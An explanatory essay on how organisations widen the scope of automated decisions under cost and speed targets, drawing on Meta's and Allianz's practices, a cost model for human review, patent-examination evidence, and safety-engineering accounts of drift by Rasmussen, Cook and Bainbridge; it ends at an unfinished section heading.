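# How Targets for Review Cost and Speed Widen the Scope of Automation

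## What is automation scope, and how does it grow?

Automation scope is the set of cases and actions that a system handles without a person deciding first. If an insurer's software pays small claims by itself, its scope includes those claims and the act of paying them. Organisations often widen the scope over time, and they mostly track cost and speed as they do so.

In 2025 Meta was preparing an unusually large widening of automation scope. NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which check before release whether a new feature or changed algorithm could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or help spread false or toxic content. Human evaluators had done almost all of this work, and an update could not go out to users until they approved it. Under the new procedure,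 a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but the team can choose it, for instance when a project involves new risks.

A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more things faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, creates higher risks, because the company becomes less likely to prevent harmful side effects before they reach the public. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it kept human expertise for novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated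 decisions on projects no person had assessed. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* reports that Meta also cited the more than $8 billion it had put into its privacy programme. The documents show Meta considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which seems to conflict with its "low-risk" description. A change in a sensitive area can still be low-risk, so much depends on which changes Meta counts as low-risk.

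The plan went ahead, at least in outline. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them afterwards, and people would still review high or novel risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays the New York Times. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer, told staff in a memo that automation had made compliance outcomes more accurate and reliable, and that some areas therefore needed fewer roles (quoted in Molla, *Meta says it's replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*). By the following spring, Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) described tens of thousands of reviews a year, in which AI usually makes the first pass and experts double-check it. Manual work was to be "the fallback — not the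 default". Meta considers the new process faster and better, but the post gives no error rate from before or after the change, and no figure for how many reviews an expert sees before launch, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the process is better.

### The terms, on one insurance claim

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a much smaller case, the insurer's handling of claims for spoiled food in Australia. A storm cuts the power to a house in Adelaide, A$250 worth of food goes bad, and the customer claims online. Software agents check the policy, compare the claim with weather records, look for signs of fraud and work out a payment. A person then decides on the payment. Allianz limits the process to claims under A$500.

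Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 of these claims a month and lets the system pay some of them by itself. The review cost is the money and staff time spent on having a person check one case. A claims handler needs 12 minutes per claim, which comes to A$12 at A$60 an hour. Throughput is the number of cases completed in a given time, and one handler can complete five an hour. The software gives every claim a risk score from 0 to 100, pays those that score below 20 and passes the rest to a handler. The risk threshold, the score below which the system handles a case automatically, is therefore 20. If 400 of the 1,000 claims fall below it, the automation rate, or share of cases completed with no human review, is 40%. Insurers and banks call this the straight-through processing rate. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports a rate of 49.7% for German pet insurance claims in 2025.

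The automation rate can change while the scope stays the same. After a storm, the insurer receives many small food claims and its overall automation rate rises, though nobody has changed what the system may do.

Review cost, throughput and automation rate all look better to managers whenever a claim is automated instead of going to a handler. A countervailing measure gets worse when automation goes too far. For example, the imaginary insurer could pick 50 automatically paid claims at random each month, have a handler check them, and record the share with a wrong payment. Each month's audit would take ten hours of staff time, so managers would always be tempted to drop it. Allianz uses a similar kind of measure for its food claims, with dashboards that compare the AI's output with actual claim outcomes.

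### Five ways in which scope widens

The most obvious way to widen the scope of automation is to relax the risk threshold. If the insurer moves it from 20 to 35, the system starts paying claims that it used to pass on for review. The automation rate can depend almost entirely on how much error an organisation tolerates. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies approval rules to past transactions and reports that, on one data set, the automation rate was 84.4% with a 2% limit on errors among approved cases, and zero with a 0.1% limit. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) likewise reports that Meta's automated code review approved a larger share of changes, 60.31%, after the company moved its threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk. Somebody has to change the threshold, though it may be an analyst adjusting a setting. The scope also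 grows with the threshold still at 20 if engineers retrain the risk model and its scores come out lower.

The second way scope grows is by adding new kinds of case. Allianz is exploring whether to use the food-claim design for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage. Allianz says its assistant for claims handlers, which leaves the final decision to the handler, began with motor claims and later expanded to property. An insurer would normally decide on such a step in a meeting. At Meta, product teams choose whether to ask for a human review, so the set of features that no reviewer examines can grow through many separate decisions by teams working toward a launch.

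Scope also widens when a system that used to recommend starts to act. Suppose the insurer's software at first only proposed payments and handlers confirmed them. After some months, the managers find that the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the person changes the system's decision, is 1%, so they remove the confirmation. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a working system that follows this pattern. Operators accept or override suggestions, and the system later carries out the steps in which it has high confidence, while riskier steps still need an operator's approval. Meta made a similar change to its support assistant, which now answers questions and also acts for users on "a growing set of requests", in the company's words as reported in Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff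 with AI, expands access to AI support bot*.

A low override rate may mean that the recommendations are good, or that the handlers have stopped reading them. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a more deliberate procedure, in which an AI agent earns autonomy one skill at a time. A supervisor first reviews every output in isolation, then a person approves each output before it has any outside effect, and at the top tier a person steps in only for exceptions. Promotion checks use the share of outputs that needed human correction in a fixed run of consecutive cases, and the scheme also records an explicit human authorisation. Each widening of scope is therefore a decision that can be traced to a person. But the correction rate is still unreliable, because it also falls when reviewers stop reading the outputs.

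Automation scope also grows when review moves from before an action to after it. The handler at first approves each claim before payment, then checks paid claims the next morning, then checks one in twenty of them, and finally checks none. The claim enters automation scope at the first of these changes, because the money now leaves before anyone decides. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same progression in software security, from a person "in the loop", who approves each action, to one "on the loop", who watches a stream of actions, to one "out of the loop", who gets a summary afterwards. It gives two causes. People who oversee a system that is usually right stop genuinely checking it, which can happen without anyone deciding that they should. And when a machine finishes in seconds, a human approval step becomes a bottleneck, so organisations decide to remove it.

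The term "human-in-the-loop" can hide this movement. Allianz uses it for its Australian food claims, where a professional confirms every payout, and in its general AI principles, where it means that designated people monitor a system and can intervene. Under the looser meaning, half of the German pet claims can go through without anyone handling them and still count as "human-in-the-loop". The timing of human review matters more when a late check can undo less. An insurer can try to recover A$250 paid in error, but when Meta's auditors review a low-risk update after the AI has cleared it, any problem they find may already have reached users.

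Finally, one person may come to supervise more systems. A handler with 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and a handler with 120 has four. A person still formally decides every claim, so the automation rate does not change. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) describes a similar but much larger change that Meta considered, in which much smaller human teams would oversee "virtual workers". Some scenarios shrank some teams by up to 60% through layoffs and redeployment. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 and called off planning for a second wave, while internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity it had hoped for. On a smaller scale, the change can happen without a plan when a handler leaves, the manager does not fill the vacancy, and the remaining staff divide up the queue.

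Each of these changes looks like a gain on the imaginary insurer's books. The table shows them separately, based on 12 minutes for a full check.

| Change | What happens to the claims | Handler hours a month | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold moves from 20 to 35 | The system pays 200 more food claims | 120 → 80 | 200 customers skip the queue |
| System takes on 300 travel-delay claims | It pays the 120 that score below 20 | 60 → 36 | 120 customers skip the queue |
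| Recommendation becomes action | Handlers stop confirming 400 proposed payments, at 3 minutes each | 20 → 0 | 400 payments leave at once |
| Review moves to after payment, then to one claim in 20 | Handlers check 20 paid claims instead of 400 unpaid ones | 80 → 4 | 400 payments leave at once |
| Each handler takes three times as many claims | 600 claims get 4 minutes each instead of 12 | 120 → 40 | Handling time falls by two thirds |

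The last two columns would be the same whether every extra payment was correct or a tenth of them were wrong, because neither column includes missed harm, the loss from errors that human review would have caught. Companies often advertise automation with figures like these. Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process* reports, citing the travel insurer Allianz Partners, that the average life of a claim fell from 19 days to four and that 65% of claims are eligible for automated processing.

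### Better automation, or better figures

Widening the scope of automation can still be justified. Before Allianz automated the routine steps, a customer could wait four days or more for a small food claim because the staff were busy with serious storm damage. That delay was a drawback of using people for everything. *Continuous Autonomous Refactoring* (2026), which concerns AI systems that maintain software, treats escalating too many low-risk cases to people as a design failure and examines what evidence would justify widening the scope of autonomous action.

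Meta's content moderation shows how hard that evidence can be to interpret even when a company publishes something about quality. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays Financial Times reporting, the company had handed roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason, and says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more real violations. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), employees told the Guardian that the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. The 13% figure comes from internal tests, and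 Infobae, in *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), found no account of how Meta ran them, what it counted as an error or which languages it covered.

Both sides could be right. Suppose that 90 of every 100 human errors had occurred in English and 10 in other languages, and that AI cut the English errors by a fifth and raised the others by half. Total errors would fall 13%, from 100 to 87, while moderation in the other languages would get markedly worse. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* gives a similar warning about its own system, that decline becomes hard to detect in aggregated metrics as automation reaches rarer situations. An average therefore cannot establish that AI meets Meta's published condition for going AI-first, which is that the technology consistently outperforms its current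 methods in all tests.

One would expect lower review cost and higher throughput if the system had become good enough to work alone, but also if it had not and nobody was counting the errors. When does a wider automation scope reflect better automation rather than only what the organisation measures?

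## When does removing human review pay, and what if harm is left out of the sum?

Human review of a case pays when it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Let c be the review cost of one case, p the chance that the system decides the case wrongly, r the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and L the average loss from an error that goes through. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a person checks the case first, the organisation pays c and still loses (1 − r) × p × L, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is therefore cheaper when

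c + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L

which simplifies to

c < r × p × L.

The imaginary Australian insurer pays A$12 to review a food claim. Suppose that handlers catch 80% of wrong payments and that a wrong payment loses the full A$250. Review then saves money only if more than 6% of such claims would otherwise be paid wrongly, since 12 ÷ (0.8 × 250) = 0.06. For a claim of A$500, the threshold is 3%.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar favours review when q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the chance that the software has read a field correctly and r_H is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. Substituting 1 − p for q and (1 − r) × p for r_H gives the rule above.

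Since L differs from case to case, no single risk threshold suits them all. Lonkar contrasts a misread letter in a paragraph of text with an amount of 1,250.00 that the software reads as 12,500.00. If an error would cost $400,000, a $5 review is worthwhile even at a 0.01% chance of error, because it prevents $32 of loss on average. A system that routes cases by p alone would process that case without review.

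### Chow's rule for reading machines

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off in the 1950s for machines that read characters on cheques and other business documents. Chow developed it in two papers, from 1957 and 1970, first at Burroughs and then at IBM. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The more recent *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model, but the 1957 paper already sets costs for errors, rejections and correct readings.

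Chow's machine can either name a printed character or reject it, and a rejected character goes to a second scan or to manual inspection. Write W_e for the cost of an error, W_r for the cost of a rejection and W_c for the cost of a correct reading. The machine should reject a character whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds

t = (W_r − W_c) ÷ (W_e − W_c).

If a correct reading costs nothing, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, or c ÷ L. The machine then rejects when c < p × L, which is the review rule with r at 100%. Chow's model does not treat the inspector's mistakes separately, so including them means adding their cost to the cost of a rejection.

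Chow also showed that each further rejection prevents fewer errors as the machine rejects more. If the machine already rejects every character whose chance of error is above a threshold t, each further rejection removes only t errors on average. At a threshold of 1%, the next 100 characters sent to an inspector will contain about one mistake and 99 correct readings.

The 1970 paper also describes a problem that remains today, which is that errors are harder to count than rejections. The machine records every rejection, but somebody has to look for the errors. Chow showed that if the machine's probabilities are accurate, one can calculate the error rate from the way the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without finding any errors. But the probabilities are often inaccurate, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then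 no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The calculated error rate also becomes unreliable, and it will be too low if the model is overconfident.

### Four bands of risk

Consider a company that handles 100,000 cases a month. Its software sorts them into four bands of 25,000 by their chance of error. A review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and an error that goes through costs $4,000.

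| Risk band | Chance of error | Errors that review catches | Cost of reviewing the band | Loss that review prevents | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.01% | 2 | $125,000 | $8,000 | $62,500 |
| Low | 0.05% | 10 | $125,000 | $40,000 | $12,500 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 100 | $125,000 | $400,000 | $1,250 |
| High | 5% | 1,000 | $125,000 | $4,000,000 | $125 |

The break-even risk is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 4,000), or about 0.16%, so the company should automate the very low and low bands and keep reviewing the other two. Compared with reviewing everything, this saves $250,000 a month and adds $48,000 of missed harm, a net gain of $202,000. Reviewing the automated bands would catch twelve more errors a month, which is a fair objection to automating them, but it would cost more than $20,000 per error caught, five times the loss from an error.

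The rule favours a good deal of automation even with all the harm included. The choice of bands is also fairly robust, since the company would have to be wrong about L by a factor of three before it chose wrongly for either the low or the medium band.

### When the organisation counts only part of the loss

If only a tenth of each loss reaches the company's accounts, because customers bear the rest or nobody records it, the company treats an error as costing $400. Reviewing the medium band still costs $125,000 but now appears to prevent only $40,000 in losses, so the company automates it and records a gain of $85,000. The errors that review would have caught do $400,000 of harm in full, so everyone together is $275,000 worse off. If none of the loss reaches the accounts, reviewing even the high band appears wasteful.

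| Share of loss counted | Bands automated | Automation rate | Review cost | Missed harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Very low, low | 50% | $250,000 | $48,000 | $298,000 |
| A tenth | Very low, low, medium | 75% | $125,000 | $448,000 | $573,000 |
| None | All four | 100% | $0 | $4,448,000 | $4,448,000 |

Reviewing all 100,000 cases would cost $500,000 and miss no harm. A company that counts only a tenth of the loss ends up worse off, at $573,000. Automating the very low and low bands saves it money, but automating the medium band loses more than that.

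The company will keep reviewing the medium band as long as it counts at least 31% of the loss, and the high band as long as it counts a little over 3%. So a company that counts only some of the harm will usually keep reviewing its most dangerous cases but wrongly stop reviewing the medium band, where errors are rare enough that each reviewer seldom sees one.

Lonkar's full model sets the risk threshold to minimise the sum of three quantities: the loss from documents that the software accepts by itself, the loss that remains after review, and the review cost multiplied by λ, a weight for how much the organisation cares about review effort relative to error. Counting only a tenth of the loss has the same effect as setting λ at 10, which treats a $5 review as though it cost $50. If the losses are left out, only review cost remains to be minimised, and it is lowest when nobody reviews anything.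 A target that includes review cost but omits the loss is enough to produce this result, even if no manager thinks errors are harmless.

Public bodies can face a similar incentive. The US Patent Office collects a fee when it issues a patent and more fees when the owner renews it, so it can close a budget gap by granting more patents, while society bears the cost of the invalid ones. Melissa Wasserman, a law professor, described this incentive in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, citing research which found that the Office grants more patents when its finances are strained. She proposed that it charge the full cost of examination up front and drop the issuance fee. That would weaken the incentive to grant patents, although each one could still bring in renewal fees.

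### When there are too many cases to review

An organisation can count all of the loss and still review too little because it has too few reviewers. It then has to decide which cases they review.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies this problem for software that can either approve or refuse a case on its own. Suppose an insurer's system estimates the chance, s, that a claim is valid. It pays claims above an upper threshold, refuses those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a handler. An automatic payment is wrong with probability 1 − s and an automatic refusal with probability s. If all errors matter equally and the handler never errs, the expected error a review prevents is the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is greatest when s is 50%. With a fixed number of reviews, the insurer should therefore start with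 the claims nearest 50% and work outwards, with each further review preventing less error than the one before.

Errors seldom matter equally, though. If wrongly refusing a claim does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying one, the insurer should tolerate only a tenth of the risk in an automatic refusal. Muric and Minton leave such weighting to future work. Their main objective also leaves out the harm of wrongful acceptances, because it counts the valid cases that the system or a reviewer accepts and subtracts nothing for invalid ones. Moving the upper threshold therefore has no effect on the objective, however many invalid cases the system accepts. They do calculate wrongful acceptances separately and warn that these often need tight control, but an organisation that used only the objective would have no reason to review anything near the top of the scale.

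In the four-band example, suppose that the company's reviewers can handle 50,000 cases a month, exactly enough for the medium and high bands. Then volume doubles to 200,000 cases, with 50,000 in each band. The high band now takes up all of the reviewers' time, so the medium band goes unreviewed even though its risk has not changed. The company avoids $250,000 in review costs but adds $800,000 in losses. Its automation rate rises from 50% to 75%, the same rate as when it counted only a tenth of the harm, although here it may know what the errors cost.

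Since each medium-band review prevents $16 of loss, the company should be willing to pay up to $16 a case for overtime or temporary staff, more than three times its normal rate. If it cannot find them, it could slow its intake. Lonkar's model includes a limit on review capacity and maximum rates for critical errors, such as wrong amounts or account numbers. If no threshold satisfies all these limits, the software does not qualify to run without human review. In practice, a company under pressure may instead move the threshold until the queue is manageable.

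Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the capacity problem as an inequality, V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items that need review in a period and C is the reviewer time available. Naito's L is the time needed to review one item properly, so to keep it apart from the loss per error it is T here:

V × T ≤ C.

If reviewers cost $60 an hour, a $5 review takes five minutes, and 50,000 reviews take about 4,200 hours. After volume doubles, reviewing the medium and high bands takes about 8,300 hours. If reviewer hours stay at 4,200, the company can leave half of those cases unreviewed or give each case half the time.

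Halving the review time to cover both bands is worthwhile only if reviewers catch nearly as large a share of errors. A full review catches 80% of errors and, applied to the high band alone, prevents $8 million of loss. A half-length review of both bands prevents more than that only if it catches at least 73%.

Naito points out that an organisation learns only from the errors it detects. Before volume doubled, the medium band contained 125 errors a month, and reviewers caught 100 of them. Afterwards it contained 250, and they caught none. The band's correction log dropped to zero in the same month that undetected errors rose from 25 to 250, and a manager reading the log could easily mistake this for an improvement.

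The shortage can also be permanent. Naito considers fields such as patent examination, litigation and peer review, where anyone can submit material and generative AI makes submissions easy to produce. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If review work grows by 30% a year and capacity stays flat, doubling the staff once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the growth rates are assumptions. The argument is also weaker where an institution controls its own caseload, as a hospital does when its own doctors use AI for diagnosis. An insurer probably falls in between, since it limits how many policies it sells but not how many claims its customers file.

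### What shorter reviews did to patents

Some of the best evidence on how much worse reviewers do when they have less time comes from the US Patent Office, though it concerns human work without automation. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that cut the hours they had for each application.

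A patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an application on average, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing up any objections and answering the applicant's arguments. The Office sets the hours by technology and pay grade and enforces them through quotas that it monitors every two weeks. It has barely changed the hours since 1976, apart from adding two per application in 2010. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, it falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for compound tools, one of the simplest.

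By law, a patent application counts as valid unless the examiner can explain why it is not, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent. Similarly, in a claims system that pays by default, a rushed handler lets wrong payments through more often than they block good ones.

Frakes and Wasserman used more than a million applications that the Office had finished with between 2002 and 2012, 68% of which succeeded. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so senior examiners do not receive better ones. As an individual examiner rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points after adjusting for years of experience. Examiners with less time also contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in a patent, which suggests that they searched less. They raised fewer objections that an invention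 was obvious, which take especially long to prepare because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources.

Promoted examiners could grant more patents without making more mistakes if they had learned to recognise good applications faster. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. After the promotions, fewer of the inventions patented in the US were also patented there. This evidence is indirect, because foreign examiners make mistakes too, but greater efficiency alone would not easily explain it.

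Time pressure seems likely to explain a good part of the effect, though perhaps not all of it. Grant rates rose even after the earlier promotions, which cut hours without giving examiners the right to sign off their own decisions. Examiners at the top grades do gain that right, and they might also grant more because nobody checks them.

The result is directly relevant to the company that halved its review time, which could tolerate a drop of about seven percentage points in the share of errors caught. If all the extra patents were mistakes, the share of invalid applications that examiners stopped must have fallen by at least ten points, and by more if some applications were valid. Patent examination is much harder than most claims handling, so the ten-point figure can't be applied to claims. But the result gives little support to the hope that people can do the same checks in half the time.

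The loss may also be reversible. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Doubling the time would return a GS-14 examiner to roughly the hours of a GS-7.

None of this would appear in an automation rate. A person examined every application, before and after the promotions.

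### Errors and delays in review itself

The simple rule can overstate the value of human review because it assumes that reviewers only remove errors. Lonkar's list of outcomes to measure includes correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changes. Suppose the company's reviewers turn one correct decision in every 1,000 into an error. In the low band they would catch 10 errors a month and create about 25, so review would do harm even if it were free. In the medium band they would catch 100 and create about 25, and review would still prevent about $12 of loss per case.

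Review also delays every case in the queue, including the great majority that the system had decided correctly. Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to include this delay. In the four-band example, a medium-band review costs $5 and prevents $16 of loss. If the wait does the customer more than $11 of harm on average, the company should automate the band after all. That figure is plausible for someone who has lost a fridge full of food and waits four days for a small payment. Leaving harm out of the calculation can therefore produce too much review as well as too little. Omitting the harm from delay is unlikely to balance omitting the harm from errors, though, because organisations that track throughput already measure part of the former, whereas no figure for speed or cost includes the latter.

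Better models change the answer by lowering p. If a new model cuts the risk in the medium band from 0.5% to 0.1%, reviewing that band prevents only $80,000 of harm and still costs $125,000, so the company should automate it even when all harm is counted. But the company needs evidence that p has fallen that far. By Lonkar's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% requires about 2,995 checked cases without a single error.

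In reply to the argument from better models, Naito points out that volume can grow faster than the error rate falls. If the medium band became ten times as large while its risk fell to a fifth, its errors would double from 125 to 250 a month. Review would not be worthwhile, though, because checking all 250,000 cases would cost $1.25 million and prevent $800,000 of loss. The growing total matters if harm rises faster than the number of errors, for instance because a court or a repair team can handle only so many at once. It would then make sense to limit the total directly.

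A harder problem is that r depends on how the organisation treats its reviewers. Suppose the company halves review time in the medium band, which cuts the cost to $2.50 a case, and the hurried reviewers catch only 10% of errors. Each review now prevents only $2 of loss, so a manager could justify abolishing it with a correct calculation. A full review would have cost $5 and prevented $16 of loss. Because the result depends on the quality of the reviews measured, data from an overloaded department will tend to favour automation whether or not the software is any good.

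So two companies could automate the medium band, one because its model's error rate had fallen to 0.1% and the other because it counted only a tenth of the loss. Both would save $125,000 on review and report an automation rate of 75%. The missed harm from the band would be $80,000 at the first company and $400,000 at the second.

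## How have safety engineers described this drift in automated control systems?

In practice, an organisation sets the scope of automation through many small choices over several years, often in different departments, and nobody adds them up. The cost model treats these choices as a single calculation. Engineers who study accidents in power stations, chemical plants and ships described this gradual process long before organisations used AI to make decisions. The best-known account comes from Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark.

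Accident reviews often name human error as a deciding factor in 70 to 80% of cases. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, thought this explained little. Workers hardly ever follow instructions exactly, because the people who wrote them could not foresee every local condition, and civil servants can stage a strike just by following every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule. Rasmussen instead asked why ordinary, sensible work moves towards accidents.

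### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen describes three boundaries on the many ways people could do a job. An organisation that spends too much fails economically, staff who take on too much work cannot cope, and work that cuts too many corners ends in accidents. Within these boundaries people are free to choose, and they keep trying small variations as conditions change, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

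Management supplies a "cost gradient", a steady pressure towards cheaper ways of working, and staff discover an "effort gradient" towards easier ones. Without these pressures, random variation would have no particular direction. Together they push work away from economic failure and overload and towards the remaining boundary, where accidents happen, even if nobody intends any risk.

At the imaginary insurer, a manager who raises the risk threshold from 20 to 35 saves 40 handler hours a month, and a handler who skims the easy claims gets home on time. Both benefit immediately, while the resulting wrong payments are scattered among hundreds of correct ones. Nothing in the daily routine pushes the threshold back to 20. A safety campaign can counter the pressures of cost and effort, but Rasmussen warns that it works only while it lasts, because those pressures never stop.

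### Why layered defences hide the movement

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions in several departments and outside companies. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where docking required a different procedure, and put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to save money or time within its own job, and none could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen reads the court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl the same way.

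Hazardous plants usually have several defences, so that a single failure does not cause an accident. Rasmussen points out that, as a result, nothing visible happens when one defence stops working. Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each of which fails one time in 100, and a dangerous situation arises 1,000 times a year. All three defences fail together once in a million situations, so the plant can expect an accident every 1,000 years. If staff let one defence lapse, it can expect an accident every ten years. Yet the plant still has about a 60% chance of getting through the next five years without an accident, and its managers could easily conclude that they never needed the third defence.

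Automated decisions have such layers of defence too. An insurer may rely on the risk score, the handler's check, a monthly audit and customer complaints. One manager may remove the handler's check because the audit remains, and another may later drop the audit, believing that handlers still check the claims. Rasmussen argues that once defences have worn down like this, preventing the slip that set off an accident would probably not have been enough, because another slip would have caused one later.

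### Safety limits that creep outwards

Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, apply the model to hospitals and add a further line, the marginal boundary, which marks the limit an organisation regards as acceptable, some way short of where accidents begin. Staff who notice that they have crossed it hurry back, and often call the episode a near miss. Organisations have to set this limit by judgement because, according to Cook and Rasmussen, only accidents show unambiguously where the real boundary lies.

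The chosen limit shifts when people under pressure go slightly beyond it, nothing bad happens, and the new position gradually becomes normal. After a painful and well-publicised accident, people usually tighten the limit in one step, but it can gradually loosen again over a long quiet period.

A period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, though. If crossing a limit causes an accident once in 1,000 days on average, an organisation that crosses it every day still has a 69% chance of a year without one. If it then doubles the risk, it has a 48% chance of a second year without one. About one in three such organisations would have no accidents in either year and could cite that record to defend the new limit. A company that relaxes a risk threshold, as Meta did for code changes, has similarly weak evidence of safety if it knows only that nothing has gone wrong so far.

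Cook and Rasmussen write that staff in commercial aviation and nuclear power tend to share an accurate picture of how close they are to the margin, and have often anticipated the accidents that do occur. Elsewhere, accidents come as a complete surprise. They also observe that safety work mostly tries to weaken the pressures or shift the boundaries, and that little or none of it tries to measure where an organisation currently stands.

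### How spare capacity disappears

Better technology can widen the safety margin, but people tend to use up the added margin. Cook and Rasmussen quote Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", which holds that every system operates at its capacity because people use each improvement to stretch it further.

Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital where a surgical team could not move a patient out of the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One patient in the recovery room needed an intensive care bed, but the patient in that bed was waiting for a place on an ordinary ward. The patient in the ward bed was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen call the condition "going solid", nuclear-power slang for a boiler that fills completely with liquid water and suddenly becomes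 hard to control. Running a hospital this full can be profitable because it spreads fixed costs over more patients, but it removes the empty beds that had looked like waste and used to absorb delays.

AI data centres are now making a similar exchange. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control software, reports that its agent cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% during computing surges. Conventional controllers react three to five minutes late, so operators over-cool their sites as a buffer. Phaidra says steadier temperatures let operators safely run warmer water and spend less on chilling. A site may be just as safe as before while the agent works, but if the agent fails, the site has to rely on the slower controllers with a smaller buffer. In Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, David Woods warns that adaptations can make a system brittle later if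 nobody manages them.

For the insurer, the law implies that the manager will respond to the 40 hours saved by a higher threshold by giving handlers more claims or employing fewer handlers, rather than by having difficult claims reviewed more carefully. An organisation could reserve the hours for difficult claims, but it would have to defend that decision at every budget round.

### What automation leaves to the operator

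Organisations often justify a wider scope by saying that people will still supervise the system and step in when needed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why this safeguard weakens as the automation improves. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the others. The operator also has to monitor the machine and take over in an emergency.

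Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, may overshoot in both directions as a beginner does. Operators also need a feel for the plant's current state, and those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, and the plant is probably behaving abnormally.

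Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has little basis for judging whether a particular decision is right. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. In the cost model, these problems lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, so widening the scope of automation can also make the remaining review less valuable.

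Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Managers who have just automated a process to save money may be reluctant to fund that training.

Keeping a person in charge of every decision also has problems. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

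### Cooling Google's data centres

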